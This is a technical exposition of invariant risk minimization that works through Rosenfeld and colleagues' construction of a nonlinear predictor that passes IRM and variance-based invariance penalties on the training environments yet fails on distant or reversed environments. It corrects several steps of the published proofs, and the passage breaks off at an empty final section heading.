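# Nonlinear predictors that satisfy invariance penalties in training but fail on unseen inputs

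## Invariant risk minimization and the data model used to test it

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a method for training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources outside the training set. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* because a model can fit its training data well using correlations that hold only there. IRM is meant to keep the correlations that hold in every source and discard the rest. There are theorems on when this works for linear models, but Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a nonlinear predictor, such as a neural network, can satisfy IRM's invariance penalty almost perfectly on its training data and still use the correlations it was meant to discard on unfamiliar inputs.

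### Cows, camels and pooled data

Suppose a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, because that is where people take pictures of them. The network does well on these photographs but fails on a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

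The usual training method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how bad a single prediction is. The background is easy to learn and using it lowers the average loss, so ERM puts weight on it.

Pooling also hides which correlations vary between data sources. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine that the photographs come from two countries, and that cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other. If camels stand on sand in the same proportions and the two animals are equally common, a picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. ERM trained on equal amounts of data from both estimates this probability as 0.85, which loses the difference between the countries. The shape of a cow is an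 equally good sign of a cow in both. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data before training, a common practice meant to make the training and test sets look alike, destroys the information that separates stable correlations from unstable ones.

### The IRM problem

An environment is one of several data sources, such as a country, a hospital or a camera site, each with its own distribution over inputs x and labels y. A feature map Φ turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which is linear in everything that follows, uses those features to make the prediction. A predictor is the combination w∘Φ, and its risk R_e is its average loss in environment e. The goal is a low risk in the worst of all possible environments, but data are available from only a few of them.

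IRM picks the feature map and the classifier by solving a constrained problem:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier v gives a lower R_e(v∘Φ) than w does.

The first line is ERM. The second line adds the requirement that a single classifier be the best possible in each environment, given the features that Φ extracts. If Φ extracts the background, the best classifier for the first country should be 80% confident on green and the best one for the second 90% confident, so no single classifier meets the constraint. If Φ extracts only the animal's shape, one classifier can be the best in both countries.

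The constraint restricts Φ only indirectly, through the classifier applied to its output. For the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), and with classifiers of any form allowed, Arjovsky and colleagues restate it as a condition on the data that the average label, given the value of the features, must be the same in any two environments. This condition applies only to feature values that both environments can produce.

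A small regression problem from the same paper illustrates the constraint. Let X₁ be Gaussian with mean zero and variance s, let Y be X₁ plus independent noise of variance s, and let X₂ be Y plus independent noise of variance 1. The aim is to predict Y, and s is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Least squares on both inputs gives X₁ and X₂ the weights 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. Least squares on X₁ alone gives the weight 1 in both, so the feature to keep is X₁, which is the cause of Y, rather than X₂, which is an effect. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the weights 1/16 and 15/16, so it relies almost entirely on X₂. If an intervention fixes X₂ at a million, the ERM predictor is off by more than 900,000, while predicting Y with X₁ works exactly as well as before.

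### From the constraint to a penalty

The constrained problem is hard to solve, since each constraint contains a minimization of its own. The usual way round this is to measure how far w is from optimal in each environment and to add that to the loss:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(w∘Φ) + λ ‖∇R_e‖² ],

where ∇R_e is the gradient of the risk in environment e with respect to the classifier w, and λ is a weight that the user sets. The second term is the IRM penalty. With λ at zero the problem is ERM again, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the constrained problem.

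For a fixed Φ, a zero gradient with respect to w means that w is optimal. The prediction is linear in w, and squared error and logistic loss are convex in the prediction, so the risk is convex in w. A convex function never goes below its tangents, so any point where the gradient is zero is a minimum. The objective is not convex in Φ, however, so training can still end in a poor solution. If the gradient is small but not zero, a better classifier can reduce the risk by at most the norm of the gradient times the distance between that classifier and w. This bound is usually reassuring, but it applies to the average loss over the training distribution and does not constrain the loss on individual inputs.

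Multiplying the features by a small number and the classifier by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty towards zero, so training can lower this penalty without making the predictor more invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier. In IRMv1, the version used in practice, the feature map outputs the prediction itself, the "classifier" is the single number 1.0 that multiplies this output, and the penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to that number. The derivative measures whether the loss in an environment would fall if one scaled all the predictions up or down by a common factor.

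In the regression problem one can work this out by hand. Take half the squared error as the loss. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ the derivative in the environment with variance s is

s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b².

At the ERM weights, the derivative is +0.29 for s = 10 and −0.29 for s = 20. These values cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM stops there, but their squares do not, so the penalty is positive. For the derivative to be zero at both values of s, the bracket and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 1 or 0. The risk term rules out the a = 0 solution, which always predicts zero, so two environments are enough to identify the correct predictor, with a = 1 and b = 0.

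That problem is small and linear. For linear problems of any size, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a feature map that meets the constraint in enough sufficiently varied training environments meets it in all environments. For nonlinear feature maps, they hoped for a similar result in which each environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of solutions, but they report that they could neither formulate the right condition nor prove it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the scalar penalty as a "heuristic relaxation" of the ideal constraint.

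Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found tasks with just two input bits on which the practical relaxation of IRM misses the invariant predictor, however many training environments it gets, and does worse than ERM in new environments. Researchers still use IRM. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends it to unlabeled data, and Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, applied it to text classification. But Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence of its superiority over ERM "was limited".

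### The latent Gaussian model

Proving anything about where IRM succeeds requires specifying how the data arise. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a model that generates each example in environment e as follows.

- The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise.
- The invariant features z_c follow the distribution N(yμ_c, σ_c²I), a Gaussian cloud centred at μ_c or −μ_c according to the label, with the same spread σ_c in every direction.
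- The environmental features z_e follow N(yμ_e, σ_e²I), a second cloud of the same kind.
- The input is x = f(z_c, z_e).

The quantities η, μ_c, σ_c and f are the same in every environment, while the centre μ_e and the spread σ_e vary. In the photographs, z_c would be the shape of the animal, z_e the landscape, and f whatever turns the two into pixels. The only assumption on f is that it is injective, so two different pairs of features never produce the same input. Some function therefore recovers z_c and z_e from x, and a learner with a flexible enough feature map could in principle find it. The learner is given x, y and the name of the environment, but not the features.

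Rosenfeld and colleagues assume infinitely many examples from each environment, so any failure they find comes from the objective rather than a shortage of data. They also avoid the usual word "spurious" for z_e, because in their model the label generates both z_c and z_e. The only difference is that the relation between the label and z_e changes across environments.

The model makes it possible to say precisely what IRM ought to find. Suppose that someone knows z_c and nothing else. By Bayes' rule the log-odds of y = +1 against y = −1 are the prior log-odds plus the difference between the two Gaussian exponents:

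ln(η/(1−η)) + (‖z_c + μ_c‖² − ‖z_c − μ_c‖²) / 2σ_c² = ln(η/(1−η)) + (2μ_c/σ_c²)·z_c.

This is linear in z_c, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c². The optimal invariant predictor recovers z_c from x and applies these weights and this constant. It must use all the invariant features, because a feature map that outputs nothing also passes any test of invariance. With a single invariant feature, μ_c = 1, σ_c = 1 and equally common labels, the weight is 2 and the predictor is right 84% of the time in every possible environment.

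The same calculation for z_e gives the weights 2μ_e/σ_e², which vary with the environment. Within any one environment, the best predictor uses both sets of features and outperforms the optimal invariant predictor whenever μ_e is not zero. Ignoring z_e therefore lowers training accuracy, but it helps when μ_e changes sign.

### The linear threshold

If f and the feature map are both linear, the learned features have the form Az_c + Bz_e for some matrices A and B, and a predictor ignores the environment exactly when B = 0. A solution is feasible if it satisfies the IRM constraint. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that whether a feasible solution must ignore the environment depends on which is larger, the number of training environments E or the number of environmental features d_e.

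When E is greater than d_e, every feasible linear feature map with a nonzero classifier has B = 0, and its classifier is optimal in all possible environments. This requires mild conditions on the means and variances, which fail only in exceptional cases. When E is at most d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, there is a feasible linear feature map that uses z_e and has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor. Because IRM minimizes risk, it does not choose the optimal invariant predictor in this case. The optimal invariant predictor is therefore the solution of the IRM problem if and only if E exceeds d_e, and a simulation by the same team supports this.

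A feature map can output z_c together with the single number p·z_e, where p is a unit vector in the space of environmental features. The best weight on that number in environment e is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². For one classifier to be optimal in every training environment, this weight must be the same in all of them. That gives one equation per environment, and p has d_e coordinates with which to satisfy them.

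In an example with two environmental features of variance 1, the two training environments have μ_e equal to (3, 1) and (1, 3). Each feature is unstable on its own, but their sum divided by √2 is centred at ±2.83 in both environments, so it satisfies any IRM constraint that an invariant feature would. Adding it to the single invariant feature raises accuracy from 84% to 99.9% in both training environments, and the sum alone would reach 99.8%. In a new environment with μ_e equal to (−3, −1), the combined predictor is right about 1% of the time. A third training environment with μ_e equal to (2, −1) would have prevented this, because no direction in the plane gives the same value for all three means.

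The theorem improves on the earlier one, which requires at least d − r + d/r environments, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the feature map. For an input with 1,000 dimensions and a feature map of rank 10, that is 1,090 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues need only more than d_e environments, where d_e is the number of environmental features, and they show that d_e or fewer are not enough. But they expect complex data to have many more environmental features than there are environments available, and they call having enough environments "perhaps unlikely".

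### Where the data lie

A linear feature map treats z_e the same way everywhere, so counting directions can be enough to determine whether invariance in training carries over to unseen inputs. A nonlinear map can follow one rule in the region the training data occupy and another outside it, so the location of that region matters a good deal.

The support of a distribution is the region where it can produce data. If a camera takes pictures only by day, pictures taken at night are outside the support. Taken literally, this definition is useless for Gaussian data, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every region of space, so all environments in the model have the same support. In practice, regions far from the centre have almost no probability. A Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions produces points at a distance of about 31.6 (the square root of 1,000) from its centre,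 and this distance varies from draw to draw by only about 0.7. Roughly one draw in a million lies further out than 35. For Gaussian data, "support" therefore means the region that holds nearly all the probability. In this model, that region is a pair of balls for each environment, one around μ_e and one around −μ_e.

These balls can easily be disjoint. If the centres of two environments are 100 apart, a draw from the first would have to fall 65 standard deviations towards the second to land in its ball. Invariance is defined by comparing the environments' average labels at feature values they share, and a feature map that returns z_e unchanged would give these two environments practically no shared values.

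## Proof by construction: a predictor that passes on every training environment

The IRM penalty is built from averages over the training data, so it hardly depends on what a predictor does where those data almost never fall. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to build a nonlinear predictor that agrees with the optimal invariant predictor near the training data and follows the ERM rule everywhere else. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether a predictor that is not invariant could have both a low loss and a low penalty. The constructed predictor does, for any finite penalty weight λ, provided there are enough environmental features.

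### Building the predictor

The construction starts from the latent Gaussian model with E training environments and a number ε above 1, which sets the size of the balls. Around each environmental mean μ_e, place a ball of radius

r_e = √(ε σ_e² d_e),

and place another of the same size around −μ_e for the examples with label −1. Let B be the union of all 2E balls. The feature map is

Φ(x) = (z_c, 0) if z_e lies in B,

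Φ(x) = (z_c, z_e) if z_e lies outside B.

The map can do this without knowing which environment an example comes from. Since f is injective, x determines z_e, and checking whether z_e lies in a ball takes only a list of centres and radii.

The classifier on top is linear and has the same weights for every input: β_c = 2μ_c/σ_c² on the invariant features, β_ERM on the environmental features, and the constant β_0 = ln(η/(1−η)). Here β_ERM stands for the weights that give the lowest average logistic loss over the training environments while β_c and β_0 stay as they are. The predicted log-odds of y = +1 are therefore

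β_c·z_c + β_0 inside the balls,

β_c·z_c + β_ERM·z_e + β_0 outside them.

Inside the balls, the predictor is exactly the optimal invariant predictor, because the feature map Φ replaces the environmental features with zeros. Outside them, it is the ERM rule. The classifier is the same in both regions and only Φ switches, so the IRM penalty has to detect a change in Φ by testing only the classifier.

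### Why almost no training point falls outside the balls

An example's environmental features are z_e = yμ_e + σ_e u, where u is a vector of d_e independent standard normal variables. The example leaves its own ball when ‖u‖² exceeds ε d_e. Since ‖u‖² follows a chi-square distribution with mean d_e and standard deviation √(2d_e), this threshold lies (ε−1)√(d_e/2) standard deviations above the mean. For a fixed ε, this distance grows with the number of environmental features.

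An exponential version of Markov's inequality turns this into a bound. For any t between 0 and 1/2, the average of exp(t‖u‖²) is (1−2t)^(−d_e/2), and so

P(‖u‖² > ε d_e) ≤ exp(−tε d_e) · (1−2t)^(−d_e/2).

The best choice is t = (1 − 1/ε)/2, which gives exp(−d_e(ε − 1 − ln ε)/2). This is never larger than the simpler expression that Rosenfeld and colleagues use:

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε−1, (ε−1)²)/8).

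With 1,000 environmental features and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The bound is also loose. At a radius of 35 standard deviations it gives a probability of 0.0018, but only about one draw in a million lies that far out.

A point outside its own environment's ball may still fall inside another's, so p limits the share of outlying points in every training environment, however many environments there are. The bound on p holds for any set of training means, even identical ones, and so do the bounds on the penalty below. Only the new environment on which the predictor fails has to be far away. Kamath and colleagues instead attribute the result to training environments that "barely overlap", which lets the feature map "memorize" them. The map does memorize them in the sense that it stores their centres and radii, but this doesn't require them to be far apart. The argument also depends little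 on the Gaussian shape, since Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that it works for any distribution that concentrates sufficiently around its mean.

### Bounding the penalty

For logistic loss, the gradient of an environment's risk with respect to the classifier is the average of

(predicted probability of y = +1, minus 1 if y = +1 and minus 0 otherwise) × Φ(x).

The first factor is the prediction error, which lies between −1 and 1. The gradient has entries for the environmental features, the invariant features and the constant. Let p_e be the actual share of environment e's examples that fall outside all the balls, so that p_e ≤ p.

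The entries for the environmental features are the easiest to bound. Inside the balls these features are zero, so they add nothing to the gradient however large the error is. Outside the balls the error is at most 1 in size, so the entries together have length at most p_e times the average length of z_e among the outlying points. That average is at most

L_e = ‖μ_e‖ + σ_e(√d_e + √(2 ln(1/p_e))),

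because the length of u averages at most √d_e, and looking only at an event of probability p_e can raise the average by no more than √(2 ln(1/p_e)). The length of this part of the gradient is therefore at most p_e L_e. The published bound has the same form with a further factor of exp(2εσ²), where σ² is the largest of the variances σ_e². That factor does not depend on d_e, and the direct calculation avoids it.

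The published proof sets the gradient for the invariant features to zero because z_c and z_e are independent given the label. This is correct for examples inside the balls. Each ball around μ_e has a matching ball around −μ_e, so examples with label +1 and label −1 are equally likely to fall outside. Whether an example falls outside is therefore independent of its label and its invariant features. Among the examples inside, z_c and y have their usual joint distribution, for which β_c and β_0 are optimal, so the errors average out to zero.

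For points outside the balls, the correct log-odds in environment e are β_c·z_c + (2μ_e/σ_e²)·z_e + β_0, but the predictor uses β_ERM in place of 2μ_e/σ_e². In an environment where the landscape is a weaker clue than average, the predictor is too confident about these points, and its errors correlate with z_c. So the gradient along z_c is zero only in special cases, such as when β_ERM equals 2μ_e/σ_e².

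This gap in the proof is easy to close. The error is at most 1 in size, and the outlying points have the same distribution of z_c as all the others, so this part of the gradient has length at most p_e√(‖μ_c‖² + σ_c² d_c), where d_c is the number of invariant features. The entry for the constant is at most p_e. Adding the squares gives

penalty in environment e ≤ p_e² · C_e, with C_e = L_e² + ‖μ_c‖² + σ_c² d_c + 1.

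The missing terms enlarge C_e but do not change the factor p_e². If the means μ_e grow no faster than √d_e, C_e grows roughly in proportion to d_e, while p² shrinks exponentially. Rosenfeld and colleagues' claim that the penalty becomes negligible in high dimensions therefore still holds.

The constructed predictor also passes IRMv1, the scalar version of the penalty. Write β̂ for the full list of classifier weights and w for the number that multiplies the output. By the chain rule,

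d/dw R_e(w·β̂·Φ) at w = 1 equals β̂·∇R_e,

where ∇R_e is the gradient just bounded. The square of this number is at most ‖β̂‖² times the squared length of the gradient, and hence at most ‖β̂‖² C_e p_e². The reverse does not hold, because the scalar test looks at only one combination of the gradient's entries, and that combination can be zero when the entries are not.

### Why training may prefer it

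A small penalty does not by itself make a predictor attractive, since the optimal invariant predictor has a penalty of exactly zero. What matters is which has the lower total objective. The two agree inside the balls, so their losses differ only on outlying points. Let G be the amount by which the ERM rule's average loss on those points is lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor. In going from the optimal invariant predictor to the constructed one, the objective for environment e changes by at most

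−p_e G + λ p_e² C_e.

If G is positive, the constructed predictor has the lower objective whenever λ is below G/(C_e p_e). The gain shrinks like p_e and the penalty like p_e², so this threshold grows exponentially with the number of environmental features and eventually exceeds any fixed λ. For example, if d_e = 1,000, ε = 1.5, G = 0.1 and C_e = 3,000, the threshold is about a billion. In their text classification experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ from 50, 75, 100 and 125. Kamath and colleagues used a λ of a million to compare trained networks by their IRM objective, and knew of no principled way to choose λ.

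G is usually positive when ε is near 1, but it can turn negative when ε is large. The ERM rule has lower average loss than the optimal invariant predictor on the training data as a whole, because β_ERM is the best choice of weights and zero is one of the options. The few points that fall outside their own ball differ from the rest only in their distance from the centre, which is about √ε times the typical distance. Their directions are random, so β_ERM·z_e keeps the same average on these points while its noise grows by a factor of about √ε. With ε near 1, a rule that helps on ordinary points will therefore usually help on the outlying ones. If ε is large, the noise can outweigh the signal and make G negative, in which case the optimal invariant predictor has the lower objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the constructed predictor will "often" be the preferred solution, which seems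 about right.

In the example above, the constructed predictor's advantage is less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, well below the rounding error of the arithmetic normally used to train neural networks. No training procedure would find the predictor by following that gain. The calculation shows that the objective does not penalize the predictor enough to exclude it, but it does not show that training would arrive at it.

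With a finite training set, the objective usually has the same value for both predictors. It takes on the order of 1/p examples, a number exponential in d_e, to expect even one outlying point. Without such a point, the two predictors give the same output on every training example. They therefore have the same loss and penalty, so the constructed predictor looks exactly as invariant as the one IRM is supposed to find. Their shared penalty is usually not zero because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, sampling noise makes it extremely likely that no predictor is exactly invariant on a finite sample.

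### The penalty and the exact constraint

Everything so far concerns the penalized objective with a finite λ. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved their theorem for that objective because the constrained problem is hard to analyse when the feature map is nonlinear. The two problems are easy to confuse because, as *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) notes, researchers use the name IRMv1 whether the gradient condition is a hard constraint or a penalty.

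With infinitely many Gaussian examples, the constructed predictor violates the exact constraint. Given the feature map Φ, the best classifier in environment e has weights β_c on the invariant features and 2μ_e/σ_e² on the environmental features z_e. These weights are optimal on the outlying points, and inside the balls the weights on z_e make no difference. So no single classifier is optimal in every environment unless μ_e/σ_e² is the same in all of them. An infinite λ, or a finite one above some enormous value, would exclude the constructed predictor.

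The violation is small when measured by the gradient, as in the penalty, but the distance between β_ERM and 2μ_e/σ_e² does not shrink as p goes to zero. Arjovsky and colleagues considered using such a distance, between the classifier and the best classifier in each environment, as the penalty. They rejected it because, in their regression problem, it jumps at the invariant solution and falls towards zero as the feature map relies more heavily on the unstable input. This penalty would detect the constructed predictor with infinite data, but not with a realistic amount, because only outlying points carry information about the best weights on z_e.

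Raising λ therefore helps in principle here, though not in every known failure of IRM. In the two-bit tasks of Kamath and colleagues, the bad predictor satisfies the scalar constraint exactly, and the solution relies more on the unstable bit as λ increases.

On Gaussian data, the exact constraint excludes the constructed predictor only because the tails extend outside the balls. Suppose instead that the data lie strictly inside the balls, for instance because the generating process redraws any z_e that falls outside. Then p_e is zero, and the feature map returns (z_c, 0) on every example that any training environment can produce. All entries of the gradient are exactly zero, and the classifier is optimal in every training environment. The constructed predictor now satisfies the exact constraint and has the same risk as the optimal invariant predictor, so the two tie at every λ, including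 an infinite one. Replacing the ERM rule outside the balls with any other rule, such as always answering +1, would not change the objective.

Requiring the feature map to be continuous does not exclude such predictors when the data are bounded. The constructed map jumps at the surface of each ball, but multiplying z_e by a factor that is 0 throughout the balls and rises smoothly to 1 a short distance outside them removes the jump. The resulting map equals the original on all the training data.

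Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) proved in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* that solving the problem with the exact constraint, over continuous feature maps and classifiers, minimizes the worst-case risk over all environments under certain conditions. Two of these are that the training data cover the whole space of invariant features and that every feature map that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. The smoothed map does not contradict this theorem because it violates the second condition, being invariant in training but not in an environment whose data fall outside the balls. Toyota and Fukumizu assume this condition, and they write that nobody has yet found what the training environments must be like for it to hold in their general setting.

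### Penalties on the variance of the risks

Several methods replace the IRM penalty with a different test of invariance. The best known is risk extrapolation (REx), which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, based on the idea that a predictor using only stable relationships should do equally well everywhere. Its simpler variant, V-REx, minimizes

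Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_E),

where the second term is the variance of the training risks and β sets its weight. As β grows, the method concentrates entirely on making the risks equal.

The constructed predictor passes this test for much the same reason. Take the 0-1 risk, which is the share of wrong answers, and let R* be the risk of the optimal invariant predictor, which is the same in every environment. Falling outside the balls is independent of z_c and y, so the constructed predictor's risk in environment e is

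R_e = (1 − p_e)R* + p_e r_e,

where r_e is its error rate on the outlying points. Since r_e lies between 0 and 1, every R_e lies between R* − pR* and R* + p(1 − R*). This interval has length p, and numbers within an interval of length p have a variance of at most p²/4. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the same bound.

The argument also holds for the logistic loss, which is used in practice and has no upper limit. If M is the largest of R* and the average losses on outlying points, the variance is at most p²M²/4, and M does not grow exponentially with d_e. As with IRM, any fixed β therefore becomes too small for the penalty to outweigh the gain on outlying points once d_e is large enough. If the data lie strictly inside the balls, all the risks equal R*, so the variance is zero and the penalty vanishes for any β.

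Rosenfeld and colleagues write that the same argument yields similar results for the other objectives. For a penalty that does not square the discrepancy, this needs some qualification. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proposed using the standard deviation of the training risks instead of the variance, which they prove gives a method equivalent to the original minimax form of REx. The standard deviation for the constructed predictor is at most pM/2, so it shrinks like p, at the same rate as the gain. If the share of outlying points is the same in all environments, as it nearly is when the balls do not overlap, p cancels from the comparison. The constructed predictor then has the lower objective only if

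G > λ · (standard deviation of the outlying losses r_e).

As long as the outlying losses differ between environments, a moderate λ can therefore be enough to make the optimal invariant predictor the better solution, however many environmental features there are. The same would be true of IRM if it penalized the length of the gradient rather than the squared length.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) changes the IRM penalty by squaring the gradient of each example's loss before averaging rather than after. Outlying points then contribute in proportion to p. But this penalty is not zero for the optimal invariant predictor either, because errors on individual examples no longer cancel. The constructed predictor's penalty could be higher or lower than the optimal invariant predictor's, depending on the size of its errors on the outlying points.

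These differences matter only if the training data contain outlying points. If they contain none, each penalty has the same value for the constructed predictor as for the optimal invariant predictor.

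## How the constructed predictor behaves in new environments

In a new environment, the constructed predictor ignores the environmental features when they fall inside one of the balls and follows the ERM rule when they fall outside. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that almost all of them fall outside when the new mean is far enough from the training means, and that in some of these environments the predictor is wrong on nearly every example. They conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

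### The distance condition

Let the environmental features have variance 1 everywhere, so that each ball has radius √(ε d_e), and write μ_new for their mean in the new environment. The condition is that for some δ > 0 and every training environment e,

‖μ_new − μ_e‖ ≥ (√ε + δ)√d_e and ‖μ_new + μ_e‖ ≥ (√ε + δ)√d_e.

The new mean must therefore lie at least δ√d_e beyond the surface of every ball, including the balls around −μ_e.

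To bound the chance that a point lands in a given ball, draw a line from μ_new to the ball's centre and place a plane at right angles to it that touches the ball on the near side. The whole ball lies beyond this plane. A new example with label +1 has environmental features equal to μ_new plus standard normal noise, and the component of that noise along any one line is a normal variable with variance 1. To reach the plane, this component has to exceed δ√d_e, which has probability F(−δ√d_e), where F is the standard normal distribution function. With 2E balls, the share of points that land in any of them is at most

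2E · F(−δ√d_e).

Examples with label −1 have their centre at −μ_new. The same bound holds for them, because the balls come in opposite pairs.

The published bound, q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(√π δ), is much weaker, and its derivation contains two errors. The proof uses a variance of d_e instead of 1 for the component along the line, which turns F(−δ√d_e) into the far larger F(−δ). It then replaces F(−δ) with exp(−δ²)/(√π δ), which Kschischang (2017), in *The Complementary Error Function*, derives as a bound on erfc(δ) = 2F(−√2·δ). This expression does not always bound F(−δ). At δ = 2, it is 0.005, while F(−δ) is 0.023. The two errors work in opposite directions. If d_e is at least 2, F(−δ√d_e) is no larger than F(−√2·δ), which is half of erfc(δ), so q is still a valid bound and is at least twice as large as necessary. With a single environmental feature, q can fail as a bound.

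The gap affects how far away an environment has to be. With ten training environments and 1,000 environmental features, the direct bound guarantees that less than 1% of the new points land in the balls when the new mean lies 3.3 beyond the surface of every ball, whereas q requires 78. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that a separation on the order of √(d_e log E) is enough, but a margin on the order of √(log E) beyond the balls will do.

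Even the direct bound is cautious, because it counts only the noise along one line. Noise in all the other directions also carries points away from the centre of a ball. The squared distance from a new point to μ_e averages

‖μ_new − μ_e‖² + d_e,

so in high dimensions nearly all the points fall outside the ball once ‖μ_new − μ_e‖² is clearly larger than (ε−1)d_e. With d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, the ball has radius 38.7. If the new mean is only 28 from the centre, well inside the ball, the squared distance of the points averages 1,784 with a standard deviation of 72, and the squared radius is 1,500. Fewer than one point in ten thousand lands in the ball, even though the mean does.

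Extra noise alone can have the same effect. If the new environment has the same mean as a training environment but a standard deviation of 1.4, the squared distance averages 1,960, which is again outside the ball. The published theorem allows for unequal variances, but its bound weakens as the new environment gets noisier, even though more noise pushes more points outside the ball. When only the noise changes, following the ERM rule does little harm, because the environmental features still point towards the right label.

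### How common such environments are

Suppose the environmental means, in both training and new environments, are drawn independently from N(0, I). The difference between a new point and a training mean is then the new mean minus the training mean, plus the noise. These three terms are independent and each coordinate of the difference has variance 3, so the squared distance averages 3d_e.

With ε = 2 and 1,000 environmental features, each ball has a squared radius of 2d_e = 2,000, and the balls leave out fewer than one training point in 10⁶⁶. Points from a new environment lie at a squared distance of about 3,000 from each centre, with a standard deviation of 134. By the exponential form of Markov's inequality, the chance that such a point lands in any one ball is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so it would take more than 10¹⁵ training environments for the balls to contain half of the points from the next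 one. In this example, the predictor therefore fails even in a typical environment drawn from the same distribution of means, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the failure as affecting environments slightly outside the region where that distribution has most of its probability.

Whether the constructed predictor fails in new environments depends on how much environments differ relative to the noise within each. If the means come from N(m, s²I), the squared distance from a new point to a training mean averages (1 + 2s²)d_e, so new environments fall outside the balls when 2s² exceeds ε − 1. For ε = 1.5, that requires s > 0.5. If the environments are more alike, the balls also cover new ones, and the constructed predictor is invariant on them. Shrinking the balls lowers the threshold on s, but they must still contain the training data. With 1,000 features, ε = 1.2 keeps at least 99.98%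 of the training points inside and lowers the threshold to about 0.32. With more features, the balls can be smaller, so smaller differences between environments are enough for new ones to fall outside.

When m = 0, positive and negative correlations cancel across environments, and the weights β_ERM shrink towards zero as the number of training environments grows. The ERM rule and the constructed predictor then both approach the optimal invariant predictor, so inputs far from the training data do not hurt performance. The constructed predictor fails badly only if the training environments share some tendency that a new environment breaks.

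### When the correlation reverses

The second half of the theorem deals with such a break. It assumes that the ERM weights on the environmental features are useful in every training environment. The best weights for environment e alone are 2μ_e, and with them the environmental features add 2‖μ_e‖² on average to the log-odds of the correct label. The assumption is that β_ERM achieves at least a fixed share of this everywhere:

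β_ERM·μ_e ≥ 2(1−γ)‖μ_e‖² for every training environment e, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call such weights "γ-close to optimal", but the condition is looser than that name suggests. The inequality sets a minimum for the weights in the direction of μ_e and no maximum, so weights ten times too large also satisfy it. It does rule out training sets in which one environment contradicts the others. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the assumption natural because people turn to IRM when they expect ERM to do well in training and fail elsewhere.

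Now let the new mean be a combination of the training means with the sign reversed, μ_new = −Σ_e α_e μ_e. The proof needs the coefficients α_e to be non-negative, although the theorem does not state this. For an example with label +1, the log-odds given by the ERM rule follow a normal distribution with

mean 2‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + β_ERM·μ_new + β_0,

standard deviation σ_ERM = √(‖β_c‖²σ_c² + ‖β_ERM‖²).

The first term of the mean is the push that the invariant features give towards the right answer. By the assumption, the environmental features push the other way:

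β_ERM·μ_new = −Σ_e α_e β_ERM·μ_e ≤ −2(1−γ) Σ_e α_e‖μ_e‖².

The theorem requires this push to be strong enough, in the sense that

(1−γ) Σ_e α_e‖μ_e‖² ≥ ‖μ_c‖²/σ_c² + |β_0|/2 + σ_ERM.

Doubling both sides shows that the environmental features then outweigh the invariant features and the constant by at least two standard deviations. For label 1, the log-odds have a mean of at most −2σ_ERM, so they are negative with probability at least F(2) = 0.977. The same holds for label −1 with the signs exchanged. The ERM rule is therefore wrong on at least 97.7% of examples. The constructed predictor differs from the ERM rule on at most a fraction q of examples, so its error rate is above 0.975 − q. If the condition holds with 2σ_ERM in place of σ_ERM, the ERM rule's error rate exceeds 99.99%. The optimal invariant predictor has the same error rate as in training.

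Rosenfeld and colleagues estimate that the condition is easy to meet. If the means have squared length around d_e, the left side grows like d_e and the right side like d_c + √(d_c + d_e). With 1,000 environmental and 10 invariant features, that is about 1,000 against 42, up to constants. They also argue that γ is close to zero when the means come from a Gaussian with centre m, because β_ERM is then about 2m. This is too optimistic unless m is large compared with the scatter. The ERM weights achieve about 2‖m‖² in each environment, while the optimum is about 2(‖m‖² + s²d_e), so if centre and scatter contribute equally, γ is at least a half. The left side then shrinks by a constant factor, but with 1,000 environmental features the condition is still easily met.

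The requirement that μ_new be a combination of training means can be relaxed, which matters when there are fewer environments than features. In any direction orthogonal to all the training means, the training data contain only noise, so β_ERM has no component there. Adding a vector w in such a direction to the new mean leaves the ERM rule's error rate unchanged and moves the environment further from every ball.

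### An exact reversal

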